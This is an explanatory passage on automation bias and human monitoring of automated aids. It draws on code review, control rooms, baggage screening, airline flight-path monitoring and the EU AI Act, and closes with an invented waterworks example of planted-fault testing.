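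Other evidence on how people review AI-written code is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. In the company study, AI-written changes received more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review.

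All of these records start when someone comments on a change or approves it, so they don't show what reviewers read or which errors they missed. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong can leave the same record as one who approves the change without reading it. To test the relation, researchers could plant known errors in pull requests, including some that reviewers could detect only by opening a file the pull request doesn't change, and log which files each reviewer opened before approving.

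## How should monitoring be designed?

Designers need to know whether people fail to open the necessary readings, to notice that the readings contradict the aid, or to act on the contradiction, because these failures call for different kinds of help. In a control room, moving a gauge next to the alarm helps an operator who would not have checked it, but not one who looks at the gauge without taking in the value. Similarly, a code reviewer who never opens the file that reveals an error needs different help from one who opens it and reads past the problem.

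General reminders to be careful have not worked well. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), on software that helps doctors avoid prescribing errors, reports that measures against automation bias, including training about the bias and prompts to verify, have had little success. It includes exposure to automation failures among these measures, which seems too harsh because such exposure did increase checking in the Berlin experiments.

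### Putting the decisive readings within reach

To get people to sample the right information, a designer can list the few readings that confirm or rule out each diagnosis and show them beside the aid's output. For a blocked oxygen valve, these would be the oxygen flow and the tank level, with a note that the level should be steady. The operator then does not have to find or open any gauges.

The evidence for this is indirect. In the experiment with three versions of the aid, people completed more of the easy checks than the hard ones, which suggests that making checks easier would leave fewer unfinished. But the Berlin group did not compare hidden readings with visible ones. When Han and colleagues gave medical students and doctors a card describing what to look for on an X-ray, participants looked more but rejected only slightly more of the wrong advice.

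A separate task analysis should determine which readings are used to check an aid's diagnosis. If the aid selects them to support its own diagnosis, it may leave out the one that would expose a mistake. At least one reading should distinguish the diagnosis from the most similar fault. The readings should come from sensors that the aid doesn't depend on, where these exist.

An incident in the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) shows how a check can lose its independence. An Airbus crew took off with the wrong flap setting after the first officer had entered it in the flight computer. The captain reported that he had watched the first officer enter the data and thought that watching counted as verifying it. He had not compared the entries with the take-off figures himself.

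A short list has drawbacks too. Someone has to update it when the equipment changes, and it covers only the faults that the analysts thought of. Operators who look only at the listed readings also lose the backup that the optional readings provide.

### Committing to a value before seeing the answer

Getting everyone to look at an indicator may not be enough for them to detect an error. In their flight simulator study, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens made a cockpit indicator show the wrong mode during the climb. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a third of the pilots did not look directly at it. None reported the error, including those who did look, although the researchers had told them to report anything unusual.

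Designers can make people take in a reading by having them predict or record it before they see the aid's answer. An operator who has just typed "tank level falling" will find it harder to overlook the conflict with a diagnosis that requires a steady level. Experiments have tested a broader version, in which people commit to a whole decision first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose which ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion, others had to wait for the suggestion, and others had to ask for it. These designs made people follow fewer wrong suggestions than designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People still followed some wrong suggestions, and they gave the worst ratings to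 the designs that reduced this most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

Fogliato and colleagues found a less selective effect in *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an answer first did not lengthen the task.

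When an aid is usually right, a general drop in agreement with it can lead people to reject many right answers. Suppose an aid is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. Suppose also that having people commit to an answer before they see the aid's reduces the share of wrong answers they accept from 60% to 40%, and the share of right answers they accept from 95% to 92%. They would follow ten fewer wrong answers but reject about 29 more right ones. The change is worth making only if following a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

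Having operators record the readings instead of a diagnosis might reduce this drawback, because they would not have an answer of their own to defend. Neither experiment tested this narrower version. The recorded readings would at least show whether operators had taken in the values, which a click log cannot. Recording them also takes time, so operators need a way to skip it in an emergency.

### Planting faults when real ones are rare

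People who almost never find a problem become less likely to notice the next one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with volunteers who searched cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Airport baggage screeners face the same difficulty, because real weapons in bags are very rare. Many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag, and a message then reveals that the threat was artificial. Screeners therefore see threats regularly, and the airport can measure how often they detect them without waiting for a real weapon.

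In a 2007 study of simulated baggage screening, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and full feedback improved detection when targets became rare again. Participants had become more willing to report a target, which also tends to produce more false alarms. These were laboratory tasks, and it is harder to establish whether projected images of artificial threats help screeners find real weapons. If the artificial threats look slightly different from real ones, screeners may learn to recognise the artificial ones instead.

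A programme could occasionally give operators simulated data in which the automation makes a false diagnosis or fails to report a fault. It would have to include both kinds of error, because failures in the Berlin experiments made people more careful only about the function that had failed.

The planted faults also raise the error rate that operators see. If an operator receives 50 diagnoses a month and one is wrong, adding two planted wrong diagnoses raises the share of wrong ones from 2% to almost 6%. That may keep the operator alert, but it may also make them distrust a good aid. Supervisors should therefore reveal each test immediately afterwards and exclude the tests from the aid's reported error rate.

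### How airline pilots monitor the flight path

On an airliner, one pilot controls the aircraft, either by hand or through the autopilot, while the "pilot monitoring" handles tasks such as radio calls and checks that the aircraft follows the intended path. That path includes the aircraft's energy, such as its speed, as well as its course and height. In 2009, a Colgan Air crew failed to recognise that their aircraft had lost 50 knots in 22 seconds. It stalled and crashed, killing 50 people.

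After this and other accidents, airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and US government agencies formed the working group that wrote the Flight Safety Foundation guide. The group recommends what it calls deliberate checking, which means looking for something specific and giving it enough time instead of glancing at it. It argues that telling pilots to pay more attention will not work.

For example, when pilots change heading with the autopilot on, they check the setting, the mode and the result separately. The pilot flying turns a knob to the new heading, and both pilots check that the marker is in the right place. The pilot flying then selects a mode, and both check the mode indicator. When the autopilot turns the aircraft, both check the flight instruments to confirm the turn. For changes to the flight path, the group also recommends that both pilots point to the new entry while one confirms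 it aloud.

How often pilots should look depends on how likely a deviation is and how serious it would be. The working group divides a flight into three levels of vulnerability.

| Vulnerability | Examples | How often to look | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Level cruise, parked with brakes set | As often as when flying straight and level by hand | Allowed, but not for both pilots at once |
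| Medium | Most of a climb or descent, taxiing away from runways | As often as when approaching a change by hand | Only essential ones, normally for the pilot monitoring |
| High | Starting a turn, the last 1,000 feet before levelling off, close to the ground | As often as when making a major change by hand | Avoided if possible |

The group's rule of thumb is to look often enough to notice a deviation before it becomes unmanageable. It gives no number of looks per minute because no quantitative guidance exists. Pilots can also rearrange their work to leave more time for monitoring, for example by discussing the approach before they start to descend. A pilot who has to look down at a chart should say so, so that the other pilot can watch more closely.

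The evidence that monitoring matters is stronger than the evidence that these measures work. In an archive of more than 15,000 observations, observers on routine flights rated crews' monitoring before take-off. Crews rated poor averaged 2.1 mismanaged errors, compared with 0.7 for crews rated good. The group warns that fatigue or overload could cause both poor monitoring and errors. The same observers also recorded the errors, so seeing a crew make mistakes could have lowered its monitoring rating.

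The working group based its recommendations on current practice and its members' expertise. Experienced pilots report similar habits. Bhana (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, surveyed 273 airline pilots, some of whom called out mode changes or deliberately treated the automation as an unreliable colleague. One went through six checks at every change of course, speed or height, including the time, the direction of the turn and the behaviour of the throttles. Many said they had developed such habits on their own. The survey did not measure whether these habits helped pilots catch errors.

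US airlines have had to train pilots in monitoring since March 2019. *Flightpath Management* (2022), a non-binding guide from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), further recommends that the whole crew treat the flight path as its highest priority and that each pilot know the aircraft's current and desired paths. It also recommends that other pilots take over as many unrelated tasks as possible from the pilot flying. The FAA based this advice on studies of accidents and incidents, which can identify a problem without showing that a particular remedy solves it.

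### Making sense of the flight

Billman, Mumaw and Feary (2020) argue in *A Model of Monitoring as Sensemaking* that good monitoring is more than a pattern of eye movements. In their model, a pilot starts with a question, such as whether the aircraft will be low enough at the next point on the route. The pilot finds the relevant readings, compares them with what they expected and decides whether to act. They then use the answer to update their understanding of the flight, which leads them to the next question.

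*The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021) tested an hour of training based on this idea. Nineteen first officers flew two simulated descents before the training and two afterwards. The captain, secretly working with the researchers, made deliberate mistakes, such as selecting the wrong mode. Across the four flights, the pilots faced 15 problems of this kind, and the researchers scored their responses from 1 (bad) to 4 (ideal).

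The average score rose from 2.80 to 3.23. Thirteen pilots improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. The study had no untrained control group, so practice in the first session could explain the gain. The pilots returned to the same simulator with the same unhelpful captain, which may have made them more suspicious. The researchers also tested them immediately, so it is unknown whether any benefit lasted.

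The gain differed between the two pairs of flights. On the first pair, pilots who had not yet had the training averaged 2.51, and pilots who had completed it averaged 3.28. On the second pair, the averages were 3.17 and 3.19. Different pilots flew each pair before and after training, so differences in skill may have exaggerated the gain on the first pair and hidden a gain on the second.

An initial inspection of the eye-tracking data showed no difference in where pilots looked before and after training. If the training did help, it may have changed how they used the information more than which displays they looked at. This can't be determined from the eye-tracking data, because the analysis distinguished between displays but not between the individual readings on them.

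The same experiment tested turning off the flight director, a guidance symbol on the main flight display, for the pilot monitoring. The researchers expected this to make pilots look around more widely. But during the final approach, pilots spent 49% of the time looking at that display with the symbol off and 41% with it on. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but it does not support the researchers' expectation.

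### Logs as an early warning

Supervisors can use a log of the readings people check to spot skipped checks before an accident. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the people who later followed the aid's false diagnosis were already checking less than the others while the aid was still right, and a supervisor with access to the log could have seen this.

Suppose such a warning had a cut-off of 69% of the relevant parameters, halfway between the two groups' averages. We estimate from the paper's test statistic that it would have flagged about four in five of the people who later erred and about one in five of those who caught the error. This assumes that each group's scores followed a bell curve, which they could do only roughly so close to 100%. We also chose the cut-off using results from the same 23 people, so it could work less well elsewhere.

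A good score is weaker evidence that all is well, because people can open every necessary reading and still miss the error. The log becomes less informative once people know that supervisors judge them on it. An operator can open four gauges in three seconds and get a perfect score without reading any of them. Supervisors could set a minimum time for each reading, but operators could then leave a gauge open while they do something else. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that pilots put more emphasis on whatever they know instructors will evaluate, which is a good reason to evaluate monitoring but also to avoid doing so by counting clicks.

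Logs are more useful for finding design faults than for scoring operators. If most operators skip the same reading, it may be unnecessary or take too long to open. If only one operator skips it, managers will learn more by talking to that person than from a score. Removing names before managers see the figures gives operators less reason to open readings just to look diligent, but it also makes individual problems harder to find. Planted faults separately test whether operators with high scores catch errors.

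### A legal requirement to consider automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency the article calls automation bias, and to disregard that output when necessary.

An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

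Article 14 does not set a minimum share of information to check or a minimum detection rate. A warning about errors increased checking in *Check the box!*, but explicit instructions did not prevent the crashes in Victor and colleagues' experiment. To find out whether oversight works, a provider would have to measure how often people catch wrong outputs.

### A plan for one control room

In this invented example, a waterworks has eight operators, who work one at a time with an automated aid that raises alarms and names the cause. The engineers begin with three faults that could do serious harm and list the readings that would confirm or rule out each one.

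| Aid's diagnosis | Decisive readings | Pattern if the aid is right | Most similar fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked filter | Flow, pressure drop across the filter | Low flow, large pressure drop | Partly closed valve: low flow, small pressure drop |
| Leaking main | Flow at the pumps and at the reservoir, reservoir level | Less water arrives than leaves, reservoir fills slowly | Faulty reservoir flow meter: reservoir fills normally |
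| Chlorine pump stopped | Chlorine in the water, chlorine tank level | Chlorine falls, tank level is steady | Faulty chlorine sensor: tank level keeps falling normally |

When an alarm sounds, the screen shows the decisive readings but not yet the diagnosis. The operator marks each reading as low, normal or high, or as steady or falling for the chlorine tank. The diagnosis then appears next to the pattern of readings it requires. Marking the readings takes about 15 seconds, and the operator can skip this step with one click in an emergency. For minor faults, where a wrong repair would waste less time than the checks, the diagnosis appears at once.

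For a fault that the aid doesn't report, the engineers work out how long an operator can safely go without looking. They take the time between the first visible sign of the fault and the harm it would cause, then subtract the time the operator needs to respond.

| Fault | First sign to harm | Time to respond | Longest gap between looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked filter | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
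| Leaking main | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Chlorine pump stopped | 20 minutes | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |

At these intervals, the operator makes about nine checks an hour. If each takes 15 seconds, the total is a little over two minutes. A reading changes colour on the screen only when its check is overdue, so the operator can fit the checks around other work.

To test whether operators notice errors, the software gives each operator two false diagnoses and one unreported fault a month in simulated data. During each test, a colleague at another desk watches the real plant without telling the operator. The software blocks any repair order, ends the test if a real alarm occurs and reveals the planted fault afterwards. If each test takes five minutes, the colleagues spend two hours a month on the programme.

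After six months, the operators have received 96 false diagnoses and caught 77 of them (80%). If the tests are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 71% to 87%. For a single operator who caught 10 of 12, it would be about 55% to 95%. Because the interval for one operator is so wide, the managers use the results to revise the plan rather than to rank people.

The record shows that the operator skipped the marking step in six of the 19 misses, marked a reading wrongly in nine, and marked everything correctly but still accepted the diagnosis in four.

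Seven of the nine wrong marks concerned the leaking main. Each flow meter's reading was within its usual range, and the operators overlooked the difference between the two readings. The engineers add that difference to the screen, calculated directly from the two meters. All six skipped steps were in the morning, when operators also answer calls from maintenance crews, so the managers send those calls to another desk. When supervisors ask about the four accepted diagnoses, two operators explain that the reservoir gauge was faulty last winter and they still don't trust it. The maintenance team tests the gauge and shows them the results.

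The engineers treat the unreported faults the same way. If the operator did not look within the allowed gap, the engineers consider what other work got in the way. If the operator looked in time but did not respond, they change how the screen shows the fault. They also revise the list of readings whenever the plant gets new equipment or a new version of the aid, and after any real fault that the list did not cover.

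In the next six months, the operators catch 86 of 96 false diagnoses, or 90%, up from 80%. The difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.07), so the managers keep the changes and continue the tests for another six months.
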